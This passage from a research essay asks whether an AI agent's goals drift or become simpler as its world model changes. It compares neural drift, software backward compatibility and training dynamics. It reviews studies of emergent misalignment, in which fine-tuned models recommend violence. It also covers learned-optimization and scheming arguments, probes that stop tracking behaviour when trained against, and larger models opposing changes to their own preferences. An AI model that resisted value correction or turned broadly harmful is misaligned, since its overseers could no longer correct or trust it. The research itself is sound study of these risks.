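Kissane and colleagues (2024), whose work Tsatsos reviews, found that sparse autoencoders trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on its chat version, but the same approach worked poorly for a small Gemma model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracked the direction that Olmo models use to represent being tested. Between the base model and the later training stages, this direction turned by about 44° in a 7-billion-parameter model and about 34° in a 32-billion-parameter one, but it turned by less than 4° between the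 later stages. The early part of fine-tuning may therefore cause most of an old probe's loss of accuracy.

A fixed probe is more likely to become inaccurate when developers train the model to change the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that the score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. It refits the probe as the model changes. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) shows that random drift in earlier layers is enough to make a frozen final layer less accurate, while a final layer that training continually realigns stays accurate.

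A goal that an agent applied through a fixed detector could therefore survive some fine-tuning, but would probably decay if the drift continued. Refitting the detector would take little computation. Tsatsos used 450 labelled requests, less than 0.06% of the number of samples used for distillation. A new probe was at most 0.033 more accurate than the old one. It is more important that the agent keep the labelled examples, because they provide the outside reference that the neurons in Rule and O'Leary's work lacked.

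The labels also have to remain meaningful. A list of substances that early chemists thought were rich in phlogiston could still train a probe, but the probe would probably just learn to recognise things that burn.

### Does drift make things simpler?

Drift can make a code simpler. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) trained a small network to predict what an agent would see next as it moved down a corridor. The network soon performed well, but as noisy training continued, more and more of its units fell silent and the rest became more informative about position. Nearly all of the 1,151 simulations, across several tasks and learning rules, had a similar slow phase. Four sets of recordings from the mouse hippocampus showed the same trend. Ratzon and colleagues expect drift to continue without any particular direction after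 this phase, which they suggest most experiments miss because the animals already know their surroundings well. In the olfactory recordings, the proportion of neurons responding to an odour hardly changed.

*Stability through plasticity* (Natrajan and Fitzgerald, 2025) offers an explanation for how drift can silence neurons. A neuron stays silent whenever its input is below a threshold, so many more combinations of connection strengths keep it silent than give it one particular level of activity. A network that drifts randomly among combinations that produce the same behaviour can therefore end up with more silent neurons. Slightly adjusting a silent neuron's connections has no effect on performance, so these neurons make the code less sensitive to small changes but also make new learning harder. The result depends on the limits the model places on connection strengths.

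In both studies, the network's output stays about the same while its code becomes simpler. An agent whose goal drifted like this would make the same choices, so its values wouldn't have become simpler.

In Rule and O'Leary's simulations, the code's meaning comes closer to being simplified. Neurons that corrected themselves without competing gradually lost their original positions and shifted to the few positions where the drifting population's activity varied most. If goals behaved the same way, an agent with many goals might keep only those that its world model represented most strongly, whether or not they were the simplest. Competition between the neurons kept their positions varied, but two neurons could still swap positions. A similar swap for a goal would change what the agent wanted without simplifying its values.

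## What backward compatibility costs in software

Software developers have spent decades keeping old programs working on new systems, and they often record how much work this took and why they stopped. These records cover much longer periods than the experiments on neural networks, and they include cases where the new system no longer has something the old program refers to.

An interface is the set of requests that one piece of software can make of another, and the responses it can get back. A word processor, for example, saves a file by sending a request to the operating system, so its code doesn't depend on how the disk works. A breaking change forces people who use the software to rework their own programs. Developers can avoid one by writing an adapter, which converts requests from the old form into the new one, much as a translation map does. They can also deprecate the old form, which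 means warning users that they plan to remove it and giving them time to switch.

In principle, developers only have to preserve what they promised. But according to Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, once a system has enough users, each behaviour they can observe will have somebody relying on it, whatever the developers promised. Suppose each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of relying on some quirk, such as the order in which a program lists files. The chance that at least one user relies on it is about 1% with 100 users and over 99.99% with 100,000.

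### Linux and its oldest processors

Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux kernel, has an unusually strict rule about backward compatibility, recorded in the kernel documentation's *Handling regressions*. If an update stops someone's program from working, the kernel's developers have to fix or withdraw the update, usually within two weeks, even if the program relied on a bug. In 2019, Torvalds withdrew a bug-free change that made disk access more efficient, because it exposed an unrelated fault that made a user's upgrade fail. The rule gives developers extra work for the users' benefit. Torvalds introduced it because developers kept fixing two bugs and adding a new one, so nobody could trust an update.

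Old programs read a list of numbers about each running process, and some of those numbers describe things that no longer exist in the kernel. The kernel now gives zeros in their place so that the programs can still read the list. An agent could treat a goal about phlogiston the same way, by scoring every state zero. The goal would cause no errors, but it would have no effect on what the agent did.

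Torvalds allows an exception for decades-old hardware that nobody uses with new kernels. Anvin (2012), in *RFC: Remove 386 support*, proposed dropping Intel's 386 processor on these grounds. Later processors have an instruction that compares a value in memory with an expected one and replaces it if they match, all in one step. The 386 lacks this instruction, so the kernel had to turn off interrupts while it did the same thing in separate steps. Someone had already filed a bug report saying that this code was broken and that the kernel hadn't compiled for the 386 for three releases.

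Removing 386 support from Linux saved fewer than 400 lines of code. But Molnar (2012), in *"Nuke 386-DX/SX support" changes for v3.8*, explained that the support had caused extra work for years whenever developers wanted to change the basic operations that coordinate several processors. Torvalds accepted the removal and wrote in *Merge branch 'x86-nuke386-for-linus'* that he was glad to see the support go.

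That same week, Torvalds also suggested removing an emulator that did floating-point arithmetic for processors without the hardware for it. Anvin tried the emulator on a simulated 486, the 386's successor, and found that it could still run a version of Linux from the 1990s. Torvalds left it alone, since it worked and hadn't been nearly as much trouble to maintain.

The emulator lasted until 2026. That March, the developers merged Molnar's *Remove M486/M486SX/ELAN support*, which removed the options for building a kernel for the 486. Torvalds had said there was "zero real reason for anybody to waste one second" on problems with the old chip. Molnar couldn't find a mainstream distribution that still packaged a recent kernel for it, and pointed out that anyone with a 486 could keep using an older kernel. Once 486 support was gone, Molnar removed the code connecting the emulator to the rest of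 the kernel. Molnar's pull request for Linux 7.2 then deleted the emulator, about 13,000 lines including its documentation.

The 386 code was about 3% of the size of the emulator, yet the developers removed it 13 years before the emulator. It was hard to maintain because it was connected to parts of the kernel that they needed to change. Similarly, a short goal whose concepts are central to the agent's model could need constant attention, while a long and detailed goal could take little effort to preserve if its concepts are mostly separate from the ones the agent is revising.

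### Windows and the handles that didn't fit

Microsoft has often kept individual programs working on new versions of Windows. The programmer Joel Spolsky recounts that the game SimCity read from memory it had just released. This did no harm on earlier versions of Windows but crashed the game on Windows 95, so Microsoft added code that checked for SimCity and, if it was running, delayed reusing the memory.

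Current versions of Windows run 32-bit programs on a 64-bit system through an adapter called WOW64, which needs its own copies of many system libraries. Microsoft has to maintain and test the adapter, and the extra libraries take up some of users' disk space. According to Intel's *Envisioning a Simplified Intel Architecture*, 64-bit operating systems no longer natively run programs written for the 16-bit versions of Windows from the 1980s and 1990s, and Microsoft has stopped offering a 32-bit edition.

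64-bit Windows does not run 16-bit programs, mainly because of handles, the numbers Windows uses to refer to windows and open files. A handle on 64-bit Windows can use 32 bits, which allow more than four billion values. A 16-bit program has room for only 65,536, so shortening handles to fit could make two objects indistinguishable. De Blanc's four-cell model had the same problem representing five cells. An adapter could assign a short number to each handle currently in use, but somebody would have to build and maintain it for programs that few people still run. Anyone who wants to run them now needs an emulator or an old computer.

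### Python 2 and Python 3

The developers of the programming language Python deliberately broke compatibility with old programs when they released Python 3 in 2008. Most existing programs needed changes before they would run on it.

Text caused much of the difficulty. An ordinary string in Python 2 could hold either text or raw data such as part of an image, and the language didn't record which. Python 3 has a separate type for each. In a typical file, Python 2 gave the string "é" a length of 2, because it counted the bytes used to store the letter, whereas Python 3 gives a length of 1. The developers supplied a tool that could convert much of the old syntax, but it couldn't determine which strings a programmer had meant as text. As with warmth in Arbital's example, one concept had become two, and the old code didn't specify which one applied.

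Most of the work therefore fell on Python's users. Many wrote code that could run on both versions, often with an adapter called six. Because so many programs had not yet moved to Python 3, the language's developers postponed the end of support for Python 2 from 2015 to 2020, and so had to maintain both versions for over 11 years.

Python 3 is simpler than Python 2 in some ways. For example, it has one type of whole number instead of two. But its better model of text gave programmers more to specify, because the change to strings made them distinguish text from bytes, which they had previously been able to ignore.

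### Intel's attempt to remove old modes

Every new processor in Intel's x86 family still starts up in the same state as the 8086 from 1978, and software then switches it in several steps to the 64-bit mode that modern systems use. In May 2023, Intel published a draft design called X86S that would have started directly in 64-bit mode. It also removed 16-bit addressing and two of the four privilege levels, neither of which modern operating systems need. Ordinary 32-bit programs would have kept working, and older operating systems could have run using virtualisation software.

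In *Simpler x86 Coming Soon*, Gwennap expected the change to simplify processor design and testing and to appear in products by 2025. Intel's own paper described the benefit as reduced complexity but did not quantify it. Intel dropped the plan in 2024, citing feedback from companies that the change would have affected. Tom's Hardware's *Intel terminates x86S initiative* explains that because AMD also makes x86 processors in large numbers, a major change needs its cooperation and preferably that of the big software companies.

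Intel and AMD now discuss such changes in a joint advisory group. In October 2025, AMD's summary of the group's first year listed a newly standardised feature, rather than a removal, as the first technical milestone. Chip designers still do the extra work of supporting the old modes, and presumably pass some of the expense on to their customers.

### Who does the work

For *How to Break an API* (2016), Bogart, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 28 developers to find out how three software communities divide the work that a change creates. The developers of Eclipse, a set of programming tools, have a "prime directive" against breaking other people's programs, and software written for Eclipse ten years earlier often still ran unmodified. To maintain this compatibility, they put up with awkward old code and give up improvements. In npm, a collection of packages for the JavaScript system Node.js,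 developers break things more freely as long as they warn users through the version number, so users do more of the work. The community around CRAN, a collection of packages for the statistical language R, requires the newest versions of its packages to work with one another but is less concerned about old ones.

Bogart and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to what each community values. Their follow-up study, reviewed in Wilson's *When and How to Make Breaking Changes* (2022), found that peer pressure, policies and tools reinforce the differences. The interviews don't measure the hours anyone spent, but earlier research that Bogart and colleagues cite found that about one in 20 updates to a CRAN package was incompatible with the previous version. These updates caused 41% of the errors in released packages that depended on them.

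US federal agencies spend over $100 billion a year on information technology, according to *IT Dashboard* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that about 80% of this spending goes to operating and maintaining existing systems, compared with about 75% for fiscal year 2015 in GAO's *Information Technology* (2016).

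That 80% is far too high as an estimate of preservation cost, because new systems also need electricity, staff and repairs. GAO's *Information Technology* (2023) gives a narrower figure of about $337 million a year for running the ten old systems that GAO had considered most in need of replacement in 2019. That is roughly 0.3% of current federal spending on technology, and even this includes expenses that modern replacements would share.

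A better measure is how much agencies save when they replace an old system. The Technology Modernization Fund has put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects, 24 of which were expected to save a total of $1.06 billion. By June 2025, those 24 had saved $13.5 million. Most of the savings were not due until 2027 or later, but four of the six completed projects that were expected to save money had missed their targets or were on course to miss them. The Department of Veterans Affairs has since reduced its estimate for one project from $210 million to $35 million. Many of the other projects were intended to improve security or services rather than save money, but these figures suggest that replacing an old system can use up much of what an organisation would save by no longer maintaining it.

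Waiting can also make the translation harder. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) lists 11 critical systems that are between 23 and 60 years old. Eight of them use outdated programming languages, and fewer and fewer people know some of these languages, such as COBOL. By February 2025, agencies had replaced only three of the ten systems on GAO's 2019 list. An agent that gradually forgot an old ontology might likewise find its goal harder to translate with each revision, even if it had stored the goal perfectly.

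### Counting the adapters

The number of adapters depends on how developers arrange them. In a system with n versions and adapters that work in both directions, connecting every pair of versions directly takes n(n − 1)/2 adapters. A chain that connects each version only to the next takes n − 1. If every version converts to and from one shared standard, n adapters are enough.

| Arrangement | Adapters for 10 versions | Extra adapters for an 11th | Most steps between two versions |
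|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 45 | 10 | 1 |
| Chain | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Shared standard | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The chain needs the fewest adapters, but errors can build up over the most steps. If each adapter preserves 99% of the meaning and the losses are independent, a request retains about 91% of its meaning after passing through all nine, compared with 98% through a shared standard.

An agent with one legacy goal needs only one new adapter after each revision, to translate the goal into its latest model. It could translate the original definition directly each time, which avoids accumulating errors but requires it to remember its first ontology. Or it could form a chain by translating the latest version of the goal and discarding the previous one. An agent that adopts a new goal with every model and keeps them all needs many more direct adapters. By its tenth model, it would have built 45, compared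 with nine for a chain that all of its goals could share.

A shared standard would have to stay fixed while everything else changed. The set of possible inputs stays fixed, but de Blanc found goals defined over inputs unsatisfactory. Familiar concepts such as tables and friends might work better, but only for goals that use them. If one of those concepts changed, the agent would have to revise every translation that relied on it.

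### Do the systems get simpler?

Developers tend to keep old behaviour for decades and then remove it in a deliberate break. If keeping it steadily pushed them toward simpler systems, we would expect them to remove a little of it all the time, starting with the most complicated parts.

| Old behaviour | When developers broke with it | Who still relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| 386 support in Linux | 2012 | Almost nobody |
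| 486 support in Linux | 2026 | Almost nobody |
| 16-bit programs in Windows | 2021, when Windows 11 came out without a 32-bit edition | Few people |
| Python 2 programs | 2008 | Nearly all Python programmers |
| Old x86 modes | They haven't | Few operating systems, except while starting up |

Linux and Windows broke compatibility when few users of the old behaviour were left, much as Bostrom's storage-cost rule would predict. Python broke it while many people still used the old version, and its developers then had to support that version for another 11 years. The x86 case shows that old behaviour can outlast most of its usefulness if no single company can remove it.

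Removing old behaviour made parts of these systems simpler but had little effect on their overall size. The pull request for Linux 7.2 deleted 13,712 lines and added 3,157, which shortened the kernel by 10,555 lines, or less than 0.03% of its around 40 million. Most of the new lines came from one file that describes the features of x86 processors. If an agent's goals changed like this, it would lose some goals it no longer used, but its values as a whole could become more complicated.

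### Where the comparison with an agent breaks down

In software, the people who maintain old behaviour usually aren't the ones who benefit from it. Users have little reason to accept a breaking change when someone else does the work of preventing it, and maintainers may see little reason to keep a feature they never use. The outcome depends partly on who has the power to decide. Torvalds can insist that kernel developers protect users, and Python's developers could require their users to rewrite programs, but Intel couldn't make AMD adopt its design. An agent with a legacy goal does the extra computation itself and benefits if the goal survives, so it can weigh the two directly. The rate at which software loses old features therefore doesn't predict how fast agents would lose goals.

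An AI in training is closer to the software case. Its developers pay for the computation and may have no interest in preserving a goal it picked up by accident.

For an agent that controls its own goals, a better comparison is how Linux developers treat interfaces inside the kernel. Torvalds lets them change these interfaces whenever they like, as long as they also update all the kernel code that uses them, so they translate once instead of maintaining an adapter. An agent could likewise restate its goal in its new concepts and discard the old version. Hyrum's law would also be less of a problem, because the agent would have far fewer users of its goal to find, and most would be parts of itself.

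But developers can check their work by running an old program on the new system and seeing whether it behaves as before, as Anvin did with the emulator. An agent can do this only for situations that its old model covered. For anything else, it has the same problem as the tool that converted Python 2 programs, which couldn't tell text from data. Programmers could settle that by remembering what they had meant or working out what the program was for. An agent's designers may no longer be there to ask, and may never have considered the relevant distinction.

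## Does training favour simpler values?

A neural network's goals can change during training without anyone deciding that they should, whereas the Linux developers chose which old features to delete. How the goals change depends on which solutions training tends to find. Researchers call a tendency to find simple solutions a simplicity bias. If training has this bias and it applies to goals, even a small amount of extra computation needed to preserve old goals could push an AI towards simpler values.

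### Short goals and quick goals

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider networks that learn to search for actions that achieve a goal. Developers adjust the network according to how well it behaves instead of writing its goal themselves, so it could end up with any goal that leads to good behaviour in training. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to want doors or to want red things. Its developers can't tell which from its behaviour until it meets a blue door.

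Many unintended goals fit the training as well as the intended one, and some probably have shorter descriptions. If 1,000 goals fit equally well and each is equally likely to be the shortest, a strict preference for short goals has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selecting the intended one. Developers can add training situations in which these goals lead to different behaviour, but the number of possible goals doubles with each extra bit of description. About a million goals are shorter than 20 bits and about a billion are shorter than 30, so if the intended goal is complicated, ruling out every shorter one would be very hard.

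Hubinger and colleagues also expect training to favour goals that take little computation to pursue. Like Tegmark, they compare training to evolution. A child who wanted only to spread its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Evolution instead gave children a dislike of pain, which spares them that slow calculation. Training could similarly spare an AI such calculations by giving it goals that usually go along with reward.

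A preference for short goals can conflict with a preference for goals that are quick to compute. "Spread your genes" is a single goal, but working out how to achieve it takes more computation than following the many desires people have instead. Pressure to save computing time could therefore leave an agent with more values. Hubinger and colleagues think the single goal would also have taken more room in the genome, because early humans could learn about food and pain from their senses but had no way to discover DNA, so evolution would have had to supply the concept.

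People have discovered DNA, but hardly anyone has made spreading their genes their main goal as a result. A better world model can enable an agent to represent a simple goal without leading the agent to adopt it.

### Pointing to a concept

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal would save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

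The real saving should be far smaller, because the model needs a concept of honesty anyway to understand people and its own training. Its goal only has to point to that concept. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), it can give each one a unique 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, switching to the goal with the shortest label would save around 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the model. At the capacity Morris and colleagues measured, it would save only 14.

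A model with a goal about phlogiston would have to keep that concept just for the goal, but by Carlsmith's estimate, the whole concept would still take up only about a millionth of the model.

Carlsmith also points out that if training strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, then an AI trained only to collect gold coins should end up wanting to maximise hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this would happen, partly because the goal a network ends up with probably depends on the path that training takes.

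The claim that training favours simpler values also depends on what counts as simple. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of the network's algorithm when written as code from the number of parameters the network uses for it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) warns that one could interpret almost any preference of a learning method as a preference for simplicity, since every preference narrows the possibilities. To make the claim testable, researchers have to choose a measure of simplicity and show that training favours solutions that are simpler by that measure. Research on small networks has done this for the size of the weights.

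### Rules and memorised answers

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Each network is trained on only some of the 12,769 possible questions. It first memorises the answers to these and does badly on the rest. If training continues long after the network has got every training question right, it can suddenly start to answer the others correctly too, which researchers call grokking.

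Varma and colleagues explain it as a competition between two circuits, by which they mean mechanisms inside the network. One circuit memorises answers and the other applies a general rule. Training minimises

error + α × ½ × (sum of the squared weights)

where the second term is weight decay and α sets its strength. The error keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers, which encourages larger weights, while weight decay encourages smaller ones. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same confidence with smaller weights. The network learns to memorise first because that is quicker, but if the rule is more efficient, training gradually strengthens it and weakens the memorising circuit.

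Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. The rule covers a new example with no extra work, but the memorising circuit has to store it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule needs a total weight size of 100 to reach a certain confidence, and that memorising needs 0.1 per example. Memorising 2,000 examples then needs 200, so the rule is more efficient, but memorising 500 needs only 50, which is less than the rule needs. The two are equally efficient at 1,000 examples.

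To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that they relied almost entirely on the rule. As the number of examples grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights, but the others didn't.

The theory also predicted an effect that Varma and colleagues believed nobody had reported. They took networks that had learned the rule perfectly and kept training them on a small part of the data. When few enough examples remained, the networks went back to memorising and their accuracy on other questions fell to almost zero, even though every remaining example still agreed with the rule. The strength of the weight decay did not change the amount of data at which this happened. Near the balance point, training sometimes ended in a mixture of memorising and following the rule. At least six of 200 runs with between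 1,500 and 2,050 examples settled at a middling accuracy.

If goals work the same way, a broad principle that accounts for a long list of separate commitments would displace the list once training covered enough situations, as the rule displaces the memorised answers. This is the best-understood way training could produce what Ngo calls value systematization. It would happen even in a network with plenty of spare parameters, because weight decay acts on every weight. Carlsmith's estimate of how much capacity simpler values would save therefore doesn't settle how strong the pressure towards them is.

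But both circuits answer every training question correctly. If training kept including cases where an old commitment and the new principle disagreed, and rewarded the old commitment, the principle would produce errors and training would correct them. So the mechanism should mostly remove details that training no longer tests.

Training can also make values less general. As an AI's training moves on to new material, fewer of its examples may involve an old goal. Training could then replace a broad understanding of the goal with a few memorised habits, as it did with the rule for addition. An agent that had wanted people to be healthy might then only recommend vegetables.

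Varma and colleagues are cautious about larger networks, which contain many circuits of widely varying efficiency instead of two distinct kinds. Grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, so something else must also favour general rules.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

Evidence that bears more closely on values comes from experiments in which a small amount of bad training changes a model's behaviour much more widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that recommended violence or called for an end to humanity. This effect, called emergent misalignment, can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*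 (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Simplicity might explain why training a model to give bad financial advice can make it harmful in general. A model that gives bad financial advice but is otherwise helpful has to represent an exception ("be helpful, except about money"), while a generally harmful model doesn't. If the exception takes larger weights, training should favour the generally harmful model, even though the developers' data doesn't require it.

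Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and general misalignment directly. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that they looked for ways to avoid the general kind by adding a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that discourages a model from changing its other behaviour. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), general misalignment was much easier to reach than narrow misalignment, by measures of efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the data with smaller changes to the weights, and a stable one keeps working when the weights shift slightly. This may be the closest anyone has come to measuring how much easier it is for a network to hold a simpler value.

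Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several such schedules, but none taught the model the advice equally well while causing less misalignment on other subjects. In most of their experiments with different models and data, this wider misalignment rose as the model fitted its narrow training data more closely.

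However, the original value, being helpful and harmless everywhere, was also simple. The fine-tuning data contradicted it in one area, and training could either add an exception or change the value everywhere. The experiments suggest that exceptions are hard to keep, but they don't show that training would simplify a complicated set of values if nothing contradicted it.

### What it costs to keep the old behaviour

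A model can keep its old values through this kind of training, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measures how much performance it loses. In one experiment, ordinary fine-tuning of a Qwen model made 29.6% of its responses misaligned. The table shows the results for two alternatives: a penalty for departing from the model's old predictions, and corridor regularization, a more targeted method that limits movement along the direction associated with the unwanted trait.

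| Training method | Misaligned responses | Change in accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.6% | – |
| General penalty, strength 0.5 | 26.3% | −0.7 points |
| General penalty, strength 1 | 20.1% | −3.5 points |
| General penalty, strength 2 | 9.9% | −8.8 points |
| General penalty, strength 5 | 3.6% | −12.3 points |
| Corridor regularization | 6.5% | None |

With the general penalty, the developers would have to give up about a tenth of the model's accuracy to remove most of the misalignment. The targeted method removed most of it without any loss. The general penalty discourages all changes in behaviour, including those the new task needs, so much of the lost accuracy came from preserving more than the value itself. Shen and colleagues found something similar with photo search, where a looser constraint kept the new model compatible and a stricter one failed.

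The targeted method requires developers to know which trait they want to protect against. If a legacy goal's exact meaning were in doubt, they might have no direction to use. The method's results also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

### Did the model adopt one simple value?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that emergent misalignment depended heavily on the question. If the model had switched to a single simple value such as "be harmful", we would expect harmful answers wherever it could give one. The researchers fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in twelve combinations, and tested them on 822 questions that a malicious model could answer harmfully. Answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the training data in the original model's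 internal representation. The correlation between this distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased.

Format also affected misalignment. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced it by an average of 52.5%, even though the content stayed the same. Li and colleagues also compared the internal directions that separated misaligned from aligned behaviour in different models. In an Olmo model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The directions learned from medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

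Domingues and colleagues reached a compatible result by measuring eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. Across eight models and thirteen sets of training data, models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways, and one simple value shouldn't produce so many different patterns.

Other researchers think that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature and shows that strengthening it makes a model more misaligned, while suppressing it makes the model less misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted individual features in an aligned model and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the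 time. They traced such features to web pages about villains and domination. On this account, being a villain is simple for the model in Carlsmith's sense, because the model already has the concept and training only has to point to it.

Li and colleagues object that when they asked a model to play an evil character, its harmfulness didn't depend on the distance from any training data. They conclude that fine-tuning must do something different. That seems right for a complete change of character, but training could still strengthen a persona more in some situations than in others. The two accounts are most alike for advice on different subjects, where the internal directions are similar.

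*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that one round of fine-tuning could make the lessons of a later round spread more widely, even when the two rounds taught different behaviours. The simplicity of a new value therefore doesn't by itself determine how far the change in values spreads.

The old values also survive in some form. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that further training on a small amount of harmless data can reverse the misalignment, even if the data have nothing to do with values. In the Llama model trained on risky financial advice, researchers reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2% by adding a direction for honesty found in the original model. It seems more likely that the network kept both sets of values and changed which of them controlled its behaviour than that training discarded the old ones to save parameters, because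 we wouldn't expect discarded values to return so easily.

### Coherent preferences

Larger models might develop simpler values even if nobody fine-tuned them to behave badly. The most relevant evidence comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025). Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question several times and in both orders, then looked for a utility function that would account for the answers.

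Their method gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), because a model doesn't always make the same choice. The chance that it prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the formula behind the bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

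A utility function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1% of sets. The utilities of different models also became more alike as the models got larger.

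Coherent values can still be complex, however. An agent could rank the 500 outcomes in an arbitrary order without contradicting itself, but writing that order down would take about 3,800 bits. An agent that wanted only paperclips would be just as coherent, and its values would have a far shorter description. Giving up contradictory preferences might therefore make the description of an agent's values either shorter or longer.

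One finding is evidence that training does not favour simpler values. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Its choices fitted a smooth formula, but with different numbers for each country. Valuing all lives equally would have been simpler. Growing agreement between models also does not show that they are converging on something simple, since Mazeika and colleagues suspect that it comes from overlap in the models' training data.

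The larger models were also more opposed to outcomes in which their own preferences later changed, especially when the change was large. This is what one would expect from Omohundro's argument for protecting goals, but the models were answering hypothetical questions, not trying to resist training.

Later studies disagree about how coherent the preferences are. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements. If a model values something, a better version of it should never win less often than a worse one. The table shows how often that held for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

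| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is demanding, because a single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. But the largest model was less coherent than the middle one, and time to reason made more difference than size. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) also found that no single utility function could account for six models' judgements about flights, apartments and hotels. Those questions were about what a person would want, so the answers are weaker evidence about the models' own values.

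Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did find coherent choices. Their fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told seven models that if a piece of their writing won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Work written for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat work written for one it had ranked low only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. The rankings may therefore describe how models answer questions about which outcomes they prefer, and have little to do with the goals they pursue.

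Researchers could test for simplification by finding the fewest numbers needed to reproduce a model's choices to a given accuracy. If that count fell as models grew, while their choices stayed equally coherent, larger models would have simpler preferences by this measure.

### Values lost without becoming simpler

Training can also weaken values that the new data don't contradict. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Domingues and colleagues review earlier work which found that further fine-tuning makes refusals less likely, sometimes even when the new data are harmless. Zhang and colleagues relate this to catastrophic forgetting. New training may overwrite the behaviour that safety training added, so the model partly returns to what it had learned before safety training.

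In one of their own experiments, they fine-tuned models on either the most or the least upvoted answers to chemistry questions posted online. The unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but even the popular ones caused some. It's hard to see what simpler value a model could have learned from good answers about chemistry.

The effect isn't inevitable. Domingues and colleagues trained matching models on the same questions as their misaligned ones, but with good answers, and found almost no change in behaviour. Their small training steps and single pass through the data may have helped. The harmful answers changed the models far more, so forgetting can't explain all of emergent misalignment.

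A loss of refusals alone could reflect either pressure towards simplicity or ordinary forgetting, since a model that forgets the exception in "help people unless the request is dangerous" is left with the simpler rule "help people". To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train a model to follow a short exception and a long one equally well, then fine-tune it on harmless material that involves neither. If the long exception consistently disappeared first, that would be evidence of pressure towards simplicity. If both disappeared at the same rate, ordinary forgetting would be enough to explain the loss.

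Drift can also add values. In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another by training on its output, even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* studies a model that acquires a preference for owls this way. If the model was indifferent to owls before, it has gained a value that nobody chose to give it.

An agent's goal might also drift during a long task, even though its weights don't change. Its instructions are near the beginning of a growing record, and what it has read or done since may come to influence it more. Weight decay and a shortage of parameters can't cause this drift, so it wouldn't show that training favours simple goals, though it would show that an agent can fail to keep a goal it has stored perfectly.

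### A simplification made on purpose

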